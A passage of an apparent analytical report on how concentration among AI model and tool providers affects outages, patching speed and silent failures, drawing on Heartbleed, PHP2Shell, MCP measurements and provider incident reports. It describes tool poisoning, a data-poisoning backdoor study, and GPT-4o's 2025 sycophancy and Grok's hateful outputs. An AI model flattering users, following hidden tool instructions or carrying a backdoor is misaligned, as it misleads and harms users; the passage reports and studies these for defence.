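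Sixty-five of those 76 servers (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. The HHI by network was 0.736, far above Sohail's threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market. A failure at Cloudflare could cut agents off from most of these servers at once, regardless of who wrote them.

The sample exaggerates the concentration because most of its servers came from a single host. All 56 reachable Smithery servers used Smithery's own domain, and none of the 20 others, which came from the official registry, did. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, then nine of the registry's 20 were too, and the remaining 11 were spread over five networks, which gives the registry's servers an HHI of about 0.28. That is still concentrated, but 20 servers are too few for a reliable estimate. The study also left out private servers inside companies and counted each server once, regardless of how much agents used it.

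The date of the measurement is also uncertain. Sohail dates it to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the software that scanned the servers. The MCP specification used in the study is dated June 2025, so Sohail may have confused the two dates. The figures could be well over a year old or fairly recent.

The large host did better on security. Of Smithery's 56 servers, 53 (94.6%) required authentication, meaning proof that the caller had permission to connect, and the other three failed to respond properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten (50%) required authentication, seven let anyone in and three failed to respond properly. Excluding the failures, the figures are 100% and 59%. Smithery places a central login in front of every server, so developers get this protection without setting it up. Sohail notes that developers who choose Smithery might be more careful anyway, but the central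 login protects their servers regardless of how careful they are.

The same login kept outside researchers from checking the tools. Sohail wanted to look for tool poisoning, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a tool's description so that an agent follows them. Authentication blocked the scanner from 63 of the 76 servers (82.9%). It could scan only the seven that required no credentials, and all seven passed. These results don't show whether the tools behind Smithery's login are safer or more dangerous than the rest.

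Authentication keeps unauthorised callers out of a server, but it doesn't protect an agent from a malicious server. A customer can still obtain credentials and inspect a tool before using it. But outsiders can no longer scan thousands of servers and warn everyone about a bad one, so customers depend more on the host's own checks. Sohail suggests a public, tamper-evident log of tool descriptions, which would let researchers examine them without opening the servers to everyone. A dominant host could introduce such a log for all its servers at once.

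### Running a model without a provider

Companies can avoid depending on a large model provider by running an open-weight model themselves, but they then have to do the provider's work. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined failures that people reported while adapting or running DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. They started with 5,302 posts on the models' official GitHub pages, up to April 2025, and confirmed 705 as genuine failures.

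In 61.1% of cases the program crashed, and in 33.9% it ran but produced faulty output. The models seldom caused these failures. Faults in the surrounding environment, such as incompatible software versions, caused 45.7% of them, and users' settings caused 25.4%. A customer who reaches a model through an API leaves most of these problems to the provider. Providers run into them too, as Microsoft's incident records show, but once their engineers find a working combination of software and settings, every customer benefits.

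Switching to a different open model wouldn't have helped much, because the causes of failure were similar across all three families. The families rely on much of the same supporting software, so companies that each run their own model can still form a monoculture. But their failures are less likely to coincide, since a bad setting at one company doesn't stop the agents at another.

The study can't show how often self-hosted models fail, because Yu and colleagues counted reports of problems, and people whose installations work have no reason to post a report. Many of the crashes also happened during setup, before anyone depended on the model, so they can't be compared with outages in a running service.

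## When a flaw is found, does concentration get it fixed faster?

A company that runs its own copy of a model or library has to install every security fix itself, while a customer of a hosted service gets the fix as soon as the provider makes it. How much time this saves depends on which step is slow: discovering the flaw, writing the fix, releasing it, or getting everyone who runs the vulnerable code to adopt it.

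| Stage | Hosted service | Shared library that customers run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The provider sees attacks on all its customers, but outsiders usually can't read its code | Anyone can read the code, though perhaps nobody does |
| Repair | The provider's engineers write it | The library's maintainers, often volunteers, write it |
| Release | The provider updates its own servers | The maintainers publish a new version, which other companies may repackage |
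| Adoption | Customers do nothing | Every operator has to notice the new version and install it |

Developers can fix a flaw and release the fix as quickly for a library as for a hosted service, and neither arrangement guarantees that they will find the flaw early. The big difference is in how the fix is adopted.

### Two days or 43

Suppose 1,000 agents use a hosted service, and its provider fixes a flaw for all of them two days after it becomes known. Each agent's exposure window, the time it stays vulnerable to a known flaw, is two days. Another 1,000 agents each contain a copy of a library. Its maintainers publish a fix on the day the flaw becomes known, and the number of vulnerable copies then halves every 30 days. The mean window is 30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

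30 / 0.693 ≈ 43 days

The mean is longer than 30 days because some copies are patched very late. After 90 days, 125 copies are still vulnerable, and after 200 days about ten are. The hosted provider could take six weeks to fix the flaw and still do no worse on average.

The advantage disappears if attackers exploit the flaw before the provider fixes it. An attacker with a working exploit on day one finds all 1,000 hosted agents and 977 of the library copies vulnerable. An attacker who needs ten days finds no vulnerable hosted agents, but 794 of the library copies are still vulnerable.

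In both cases, one flaw exposes everyone at first, so the library has all the disadvantages of monoculture without a quick way to fix the flaw.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable before the flaw became public on 7 April 2014. They started scanning sites for the flaw two days later.

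The biggest sites fixed the flaw quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and every site in the top 500 had the fix within 48 hours. Among the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after about eight weeks. That decline is equivalent to halving roughly every 30 days, as in the example above, but the actual pace was very uneven. The vulnerable share had already fallen by at least half in the first two days, and it hardly changed after the first two weeks.

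Some large companies also had a head start. A Google engineer discovered the flaw on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Two companies that deliver websites' content learned of it privately, Cloudflare on 31 March and Akamai on 4 April. Ubuntu and Cisco learned of it when the public did. Customers of the companies that knew early were therefore safe before most other operators could act. Concentration did less to speed up discovery, since the flaw had been in a released version of one of the world's most widely used libraries for two years.

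Hosting companies can repair many servers in a day, but some were slow to do so. Two days after disclosure, ten networks contained 57% of the vulnerable servers on the Internet but only 8.6% of all encrypted servers, and nine of the ten belonged to web hosts or cloud providers. Several of these hosts patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, more than two weeks after disclosure, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours.

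Part of the delay arose because operators didn't know they needed to patch. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They did this in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been warned with those who hadn't yet. The warning raised the patching rate by 47%. The maintainers of a free library usually have no list of users, so they can't send warnings the way a company can to its paying customers.

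Many sites also patched the flaw without replacing keys that an attacker might have stolen. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of those that did reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

### Who controls the update

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues tracked 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. For 77% of the flaws, the software makers began patching within a week before or after disclosure. But for the median flaw, the fix took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, and by the time an exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% had it.

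| Program | Vulnerable computers in the sample (median) | Days until half had the fix (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 521,000 | 15 |
| Thunderbird | 11,000 | 27 |
| Firefox | 199,000 | 36 |
| Word | 1.0 million | 79 |
| Adobe Reader | 1.1 million | 188 |
| Flash | 1.0 million | 247 |

The Flash figure makes its updates look faster than they were, because about four in ten never reached half of the computers during the study. Popularity clearly didn't make updates faster, since Thunderbird, an email program with a small fraction of Flash's users, was updated nine times as quickly. Chrome had updated automatically since its first version, while most versions of Flash needed the user's help. A supplier's control over installation seems to matter much more than its size.

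Even Chrome's patches took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. They would have taken 50 if the unpatched share had kept halving every 15 days. Many of the copies that lagged were probably ones nobody opened, since earlier research that counted only active copies found 97% up to date within three weeks. But unused copies are still dangerous. Nappa and colleagues built two attacks that make a computer use an old, vulnerable copy of a program even when the user has a patched one. A tool server that a developer tried once and left connected to an agent could create the same risk.

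Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared. The two fixes came a median of 11 days apart, and 118 days apart in the worst case. An attacker can study the first fix to work out how to attack the program that hasn't been fixed. In 72 of the 80 cases, both programs came from the same company, mostly Mozilla's Firefox and Thunderbird, so a single owner does not always release both fixes together.

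### Android's chain of suppliers

A fix for the kernel, the core of an operating system, may pass from the main version of Linux to a long-term version, then to Google's Android version, then to a chipmaker such as Qualcomm, and then to the phone's manufacturer before it reaches an Android phone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues traced fixes along this chain in *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem*, using more than 600 kernel images from over 20 phone models. Nearly half of the fixes took about 200 days or more to reach phones after the first public patch, and 10% to 30% took at least a year. In the meantime, anyone could work out the flaw by reading the patch.

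Delays varied widely between handovers. More than half of the fixes reached Google's version on the same day as they reached the long-term version of Linux, or earlier, largely because one person helps to maintain both. The worst bottleneck for Linux flaws was inside one company, Qualcomm, which took at least two to three months to move about half of these fixes from its main version to the versions for particular chips. Qualcomm is the largest supplier of the chips, so its delay held up many phone makers at once.

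Serious flaws didn't get priority either. Linux had a fix by 1 February 2018 for a flaw that let attackers take full control of a phone, and Google copied it into its Android version five days later. Google didn't recognise how serious the flaw was until its own security researchers raised the alarm in September 2019. Some phones stayed vulnerable throughout because companies further down the supply chain didn't know they needed the fix.

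Among eight flagship phones from 2017, Google's Pixel 2 and a Sony did best. Google makes both the Pixel and the Android kernel, which should help, but Sony did about as well without that advantage. (One of the researchers works at Google.)

These studies are several years old, but the SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) examined counts of Internet-facing systems with well-known flaws and concluded that organisations were still patching far too slowly.

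### PHP in October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, according to a figure quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

One project maintains PHP, and it fixed two critical flaws quickly. On 20 October the team announced that a fix would come the next day. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the flaws leaked before the fix arrived, but the team still released fixes for four versions of PHP on schedule. However, Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*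 (2026).

After that, every operator had to act. InfoQ describes people spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had installed. Reclaim Hosting, which runs websites for customers, had both kinds of adoption. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that within a day the company had patched all the sites on its shared and managed services. It had blocked the most likely line of attack while it waited for the fix. Customers on its cloud service control their own software, so they had to redeploy it themselves. Two weeks after the release, Reclaim was still urging them to do so.

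Many sites couldn't simply install the fix, because the PHP team released none for version 8.1 or older. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* surveyed sites built with the publishing software WordPress and found that only about 30% had a current PHP patch. The most common version, 7.4, ran on over 20% of the sites and has had no official updates since November 2022. Owners of sites on old versions have to move to a newer one, which may break the site's own code. Reclaim moved its managed customers' old sites to version 8.2.

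The damage seems to have been smaller than many people feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity by attackers soon after the release. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the break-ins confirmed by 26 October were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Much of the activity may have been scanning or failed attempts, though thieves who get in quietly can go unnoticed for months.

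### Fixing models and tools

Providers can change a hosted model easily because customers don't have to install anything. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the provider can add a filter that screens requests and answers, starting with every customer's next request. The filter may miss variations on the attack, and retraining the model takes longer.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Owners who want to protect their own agents will probably switch to the new version eventually, much as website owners install patches. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will keep the old version because the flaw is useful to them. Even a good fix may therefore never eliminate every vulnerable copy.

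A provider doesn't have to be large to make fixes this way. Ten small hosted providers could each repair their own service in two days, but one of them might be slow, as several web hosts were with Heartbleed. If the ten have equal numbers of customers, and nine take two days while the tenth takes 60, the mean window across all customers is 7.8 days. That is about four times as long as with one quick provider, but far shorter than the library's 43 days. If one slow provider served everyone, all customers would be exposed for 60 days.

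A quick fix to a model also does little to secure the tools around it. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a defence at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a better filter on the model wouldn't repair a tool server that sends files to anyone who requests them.

The tool layer looks more like PHP than like a hosted model. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,060 working MCP servers collected from six directories in the summer of 2025. JavaScript and Python accounted for 93% of them, and within each language many servers used the same libraries. Guo and colleagues warn that one flaw in a popular library could spread across thousands of servers. Their main example is the Spring framework, which the great majority of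 Java servers use and which had a severe flaw in 2022, but only 126 of the 8,060 servers were in Java. The shared JavaScript and Python libraries for sending web requests and checking inputs are more worrying.

Once the maintainers of such a library fix a flaw, each server's developer has to adopt the new version. Guo and colleagues found that 40.9% of servers had received some update in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. The second figure is hard to believe because Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, so a server untouched for a year by September 2025 would be older than the protocol. Some of the projects may have begun as something else, or the dates may be wrong. It is safer to say that about 59% had gone at least three months without an update, though some of those will be small, finished tools that needed none.

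*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 programs that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 81.1% used an official software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that handles the connection, and 18.9% used their own code. A flaw in the SDKs could therefore affect roughly 1,400 of the applications, though there are separate SDKs for different programming languages, and a flaw in one may not appear in the others. The maintainers could fix an SDK once, but each application's developers would have to adopt the fix, and their users might then have to update too. The other 326 or so applications would avoid that flaw, but if their own code contained a similar one, each team would have to find it separately.

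The harm from a flaw also depends on what agents can do during the exposure window. Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of the applications they studied require a person to approve a tool call before it runs. In most of the rest, an attacker who misleads the model can use any enabled tool.

### When the update is the fault

A channel that delivers fixes quickly can also spread faults quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to the Windows computers it protected, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay a version behind,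 but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once.

Attackers can use the channel too. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on the public index from which Python programmers install packages. These versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. A gateway often holds keys for several model providers, so companies that had installed one to avoid depending on a single provider could lose the keys to all of them. The index blocked the malicious versions within hours, but owners still had to replace the stolen keys separately, as with Heartbleed.

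Slow adoption protects people in such cases. In the example where the library's vulnerable copies halve every 30 days, a malicious version withdrawn after three hours would reach only about three of the 1,000 agents, while a bad update to the hosted service would reach all 1,000.

A model update can also break an agent when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose the wholesaler's payment software reads dates with the day first, and the new model writes the month first. The new model may do better on average in the provider's tests, but the wholesaler's payments go out on the wrong dates. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study of Windows programs, describes a conflict between security and reliability in all such systems. Updates have to shorten the exposure window without breaking whatever depends on the old version.

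### Slowing updates down on purpose

In a staged rollout, a supplier gives an update to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the hosted provider has its fix ready on day two. It updates 1% of its 1,000 agents that day, another 9% on day three and the remaining 90% on day four. The mean exposure window is

0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.90 × 4 ≈ 3.9 days

This nearly doubles the original two days, but it's still less than a tenth of the library's 43.

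To see what the delay buys, suppose one update in 100 is faulty, and the provider catches nine out of ten faulty ones while only the first ten agents have them. Without stages, an update breaks 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 agents on average. With stages, it breaks

0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 1.1

Releasing each update in stages prevents about nine agents from breaking but adds about 1,900 agent-days of exposure. If a broken agent does as much harm as a hacked one, the stages are worthwhile as long as each exposed agent's chance of being hacked is below about 0.5% per day. The risk is probably far lower than that before anyone has a working exploit. Once attackers are scanning the whole Internet, it could be far higher, and the provider should shorten the stages to hours or skip them.

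Staged rollouts work best against faults that show up quickly. A crash is obvious within minutes, but an agent that occasionally pays the wrong amount may go unnoticed until long after every customer has the update.

Version pinning lets customers decide when to update, by keeping their software on one version of a model or library until somebody has tested the next. Anyone who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM, and didn't change it while the malicious ones were available, was safe. But pinned systems also miss fixes. If 30% of the hosted provider's customers pin their model, and move to the repaired version only as quickly as operators replace the library, the mean window for all customers rises from two days to about 15. A provider can avoid some of this delay by leaving the pinned model alone and updating the filter around it.

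Pinning a version is harder with tools. Package managers, the programs that install libraries, keep track of which version an application uses, but Majeed and colleagues point out that nothing equivalent exists for MCP servers. An agent that connects to a remote server gets whatever version the server's owner is running that day.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits the damage from a faulty update. A hosted provider can roll back for everyone at once, although OpenAI's outage of 25 July 2026 recurred when an automated process reinstalled the bad configuration. Rolling back a security fix also reopens the vulnerability it closed, when attackers may already have studied the fix. Rollback can't recover a payment that an agent has already sent.

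## Does it matter whether a provider goes down or goes wrong?

At 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, several Claude models began returning errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation at 00:57 and had found the cause by 01:17, and that the errors ended at 02:10. An earlier fault, which made some of Claude's answers worse but didn't stop them, began on 5 August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August.

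An outage usually stops an agent from acting, and its owner can switch to another provider. In an integrity failure, the agent keeps acting on wrong answers, and the owner may have a working backup but see no reason to use it.

Wrong answers, unlike missing ones, also spread from one agent to another. If the wholesaler's invoice agent reads $1,900 as $19,000, the agent that forecasts cash may rely on that figure, and a third agent may delay an order to save money. If the invoice agent had been down, the other two would have waited.

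### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

In computer science, a component that stops has a crash fault. A component with a Byzantine fault keeps running but may send anything, including different answers to different recipients. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals, some of them traitors, who try to agree on a plan by messenger.

A system can survive either type of fault if it has enough replicas, which are copies that do the same job. The number it needs depends on what *f* faulty replicas can do:

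| Task | Replicas needed | If *f* = 1 | If *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answering after *f* crashes | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Outvote *f* wrong replicas | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree by exchanging unsigned messages, when *f* may lie | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

If replicas fail only by crashing, one spare is enough to cover one crash, because any replica that answers gives the right answer. But if a replica can give a wrong answer, two are not enough, because a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. A third replica lets a majority vote pick the right answer, as long as the system counting the votes can be trusted.

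Without a trusted counter, the replicas must agree among themselves, and three are too few if one of them may lie. Suppose agent A tells B to make a payment and tells C to hold it. C reports to B that A said "hold". B would see the same messages if A were honest and C were lying, so B can't tell whom to believe.

A fourth agent, D, solves this. Each of B, C and D tells the other two what A told it, then goes with the majority of the three versions it has. If A is the liar, B, C and D all hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. If D is the liar, B and C each have two correct versions and one false one. Digital signatures reduce the number of agents needed because they stop C from misreporting A's message, but a signed message can still contain a wrong amount.

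These formulas count faulty replicas, regardless of how many companies supply them. If a fault at one provider makes all its agents wrong together, five agents on the same model offer roughly the protection of one. A majority vote is then safe only when that provider supplies fewer than half the voters, and agreement by unsigned messages only when it supplies fewer than a third. Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, according to Menlo Ventures, so a group of agents drawn in the same proportions would exceed both limits.

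Voting is also harder with language models than with ordinary software, where correct programs return the same number. Two models may write quite different emails that are both correct. Agents can vote on an amount, a date or whether to pay, but voting on a draft contract is much harder.

### What a wrong answer costs

A simple account of the harm from an integrity failure multiplies four things:

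harm = agents affected × errors per agent per day × days until detection × cost per error

Strictly, errors continue until someone stops them, so a slow repair adds to the days.

Suppose 1,000 agents each carry out 50 tasks a day, and a fault at a provider spoils 1% of its agents' tasks. Each affected agent then makes half an error a day on average, and each error costs $100. The table compares one central provider with ten small ones that serve 100 agents each, assuming every provider has one such fault over the same period.

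| | Days until detection | Cost of one fault | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central provider, early detection | 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Central provider, late detection | 30 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Ten small providers | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Each of the ten providers takes ten days to find its fault, so the central provider does less harm than the ten combined if it finds its own sooner. This assumes that harm is proportional to the number of errors and that all providers have faults equally often. The number of agents per provider then cancels out, as it does with outages, and only detection time matters. If harm grows faster than the number of errors, the central provider has to find its fault even sooner.

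Errors that spread from agent to agent raise all these figures. If each wrong output leads other agents to produce an average of *r* further wrong outputs, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number. That doubles the harm when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

A central provider's big advantage in detection is that it hears from more people. Suppose customers normally send in 20 complaints a day per 1,000 agents, and a fault adds ten more because customers report one error in 50. The random variation in a count of complaints is about the square root of the count. If a provider investigates once the total extra complaints exceed three times that variation, a central provider with 1,000 agents notices the fault after 1.8 days, and a provider with 100 agents notices after 18. Either provider's fault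 has done $90,000 of damage by the time it is noticed, so one fault at each of ten small providers does ten times as much harm in total as one fault at the central provider.

By the same arithmetic, a milder fault can cost more in total because it takes longer to notice. If the fault spoils 0.5% of tasks instead of 1%, the central provider takes 7.2 days to notice it, four times as long, and the damage rises to $180,000.

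### Five incidents

Three providers have explained why their models or products went wrong. All but one of these explanations leave out the share of traffic affected, so outsiders can't calculate the full harm.

| Incident | Cause | Share of traffic | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Changes in training that encouraged flattery | Not published | About three days | Users and OpenAI staff |
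| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to instructions | Not published | Same day | Users |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions put back by an update | Not published | Overnight | Users and xAI staff |
| Claude, August 2025 | Three infrastructure faults | For one fault, 0.8% of one model's requests, then up to 16% | About three weeks | Users |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Three product changes | Not published | Over a week for the main bug | Users |

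In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers with several signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

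The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. It completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

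Claude's problems in 2025 were harder to see. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A code change at about the same time exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip. The system could then drop the most likely next word from consideration. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

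The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

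Early detection would have helped a lot. If the misrouted share of requests stayed at 0.8% for the first 24 days and averaged half its peak for the six days before the fix on 4 September, those six days produced about 70% of the misrouted requests. Misrouted requests didn't always get bad answers, so the misrouted share overstates the share of requests that did.

Anthropic's tests ran throughout but missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for the detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Millions of users gave the company plenty of complaints. But the simple model above also assumes that the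 number of complaints varies randomly around a steady average and that somebody can tell what the extra ones have in common, and neither condition was easy to meet in practice.

The two Grok incidents were obvious. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. According to Newsday (2025), an employee of xAI, as Grok's maker was then called, had changed the chatbot's instructions at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday. Users noticed, and xAI made fixes that day but didn't explain what had happened until nearly two days after the change. In February, xAI had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

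xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes more strictly and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as The Decoder reported. Less than two months later, on 7 July, an update at about 11 pm brought back a set of obsolete instructions, and Grok was soon praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that staff observed the responses the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours. A post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) credited the "millions of users on X" with helping xAI to identify the problem quickly.

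The July fault also reinforced itself. Grok's old instructions were to match the tone of a thread, and xAI found that this made it reinforce any hate speech already there, so one bad post made the next more likely, as with the *r* in the formula above. Agents that use each other's messages as context could reinforce less conspicuous errors in the same way.

The largest documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that overlapped in the eyes of users:

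| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut long waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug is the clearest integrity failure of the three. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it at every turn from then on. Claude kept editing code and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to do so. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The reduced reasoning, by contrast, was a deliberate choice that Anthropic told users about. Customers disagreed with the company's view that the trade-off was reasonable.

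Grok's praise of Hitler was obvious to anyone who read it, and people caught it within hours. Flattery took about three days to catch, and slightly worse code took weeks. Detection time in these incidents seems to have depended more on how obvious the errors were than on the provider's size. People reading the output helped find every one of these errors, but nobody reads the output of an agent that works unattended. These incidents exclude faults that nobody has found, so typical detection times may well be longer.

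### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant a fault before a model exists. AI companies train models on huge amounts of text from the public Internet, so an attacker may get harmful documents into the training data by publishing them there. This is called data poisoning. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase.

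Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably at any size.

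The backdoor in this experiment only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that later training may remove a backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

If the result extends to commercial models, a large provider can't rely on the volume of its data for protection. A backdoor would also be very hard to detect from complaints, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. Dividing the market among more providers wouldn't necessarily help, since several may collect the same documents from the web. But a large provider can afford to inspect its data more closely.

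### One monitor or several models?

The best argument for concentration here, as with security flaws, is that a central provider can correct an error for everybody once it knows about it. OpenAI reduced the harm from the GPT-4o update in a single night. A provider can also withhold a model before anyone depends on it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But control over everyone's answers also allowed one xAI employee to change them, and an internal monitor is of little use if the company itself wants the change.

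The case for diversity is that a different model may expose the error. A rival's model would not have had Anthropic's routing fault or xAI's obsolete instructions, because each came from that company's own systems. It is less certain whether rival models make different mistakes when nothing has broken. The software that connects them can also fail silently.

The other model can come from the same provider. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic asked two of its own models to review the change that had contained the bug. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Using the same model through another host can also help. In 2025, Anthropic's routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, or 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect either service. A customer who ran the same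 tasks through Anthropic and Amazon might have noticed that the results differed.

Variety inside one provider has a drawback, though. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and has to keep Claude's answers equally good on all three. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), wondered whether the flexibility was worth it.

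Checking against a second model also works best with many comparisons. Suppose two healthy models disagree on 5% of tasks, and a fault in one raises this to 6%. By the same three-times rule as for complaints, it takes about 4,300 comparisons to tell the rise from chance. A company with ten agents, each doing 50 tasks a day, would need almost nine days, even if it ran every task on both models. A provider with 1,000 such agents could check a tenth of their tasks and know within a day. If the second model also made half of the mistakes caused by the fault, both would need four times as long.

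So a large provider that tests its models against others could detect faults sooner than a large provider working alone or a small customer with two suppliers. These comparisons don't require dividing the market. But someone still has to decide which answer is better, and that judgement was the problem in April 2025. OpenAI had compared the new GPT-4o with the old one, and users in the trial preferred the new model, which was more flattering.

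Comparing models on a sample of tasks reveals a fault only after it has done some damage. To prevent a particular error, an agent has to consult the second model before it acts. If a fault is present 5% of the time and spoils 1% of tasks while it lasts, an error that costs $100 causes an average loss of five cents per task. Even a check that catches every error is worthwhile only if it costs less than that per task. For payments where an error would cost $10,000, the limit is $5.

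## Are rival providers independent enough to back each other up?

Comparing two models' answers exposes an error only if just one model makes it. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on every input, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail independently on 1% of inputs, the vote fails on about 0.03%.

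### Twenty-seven programs for one task

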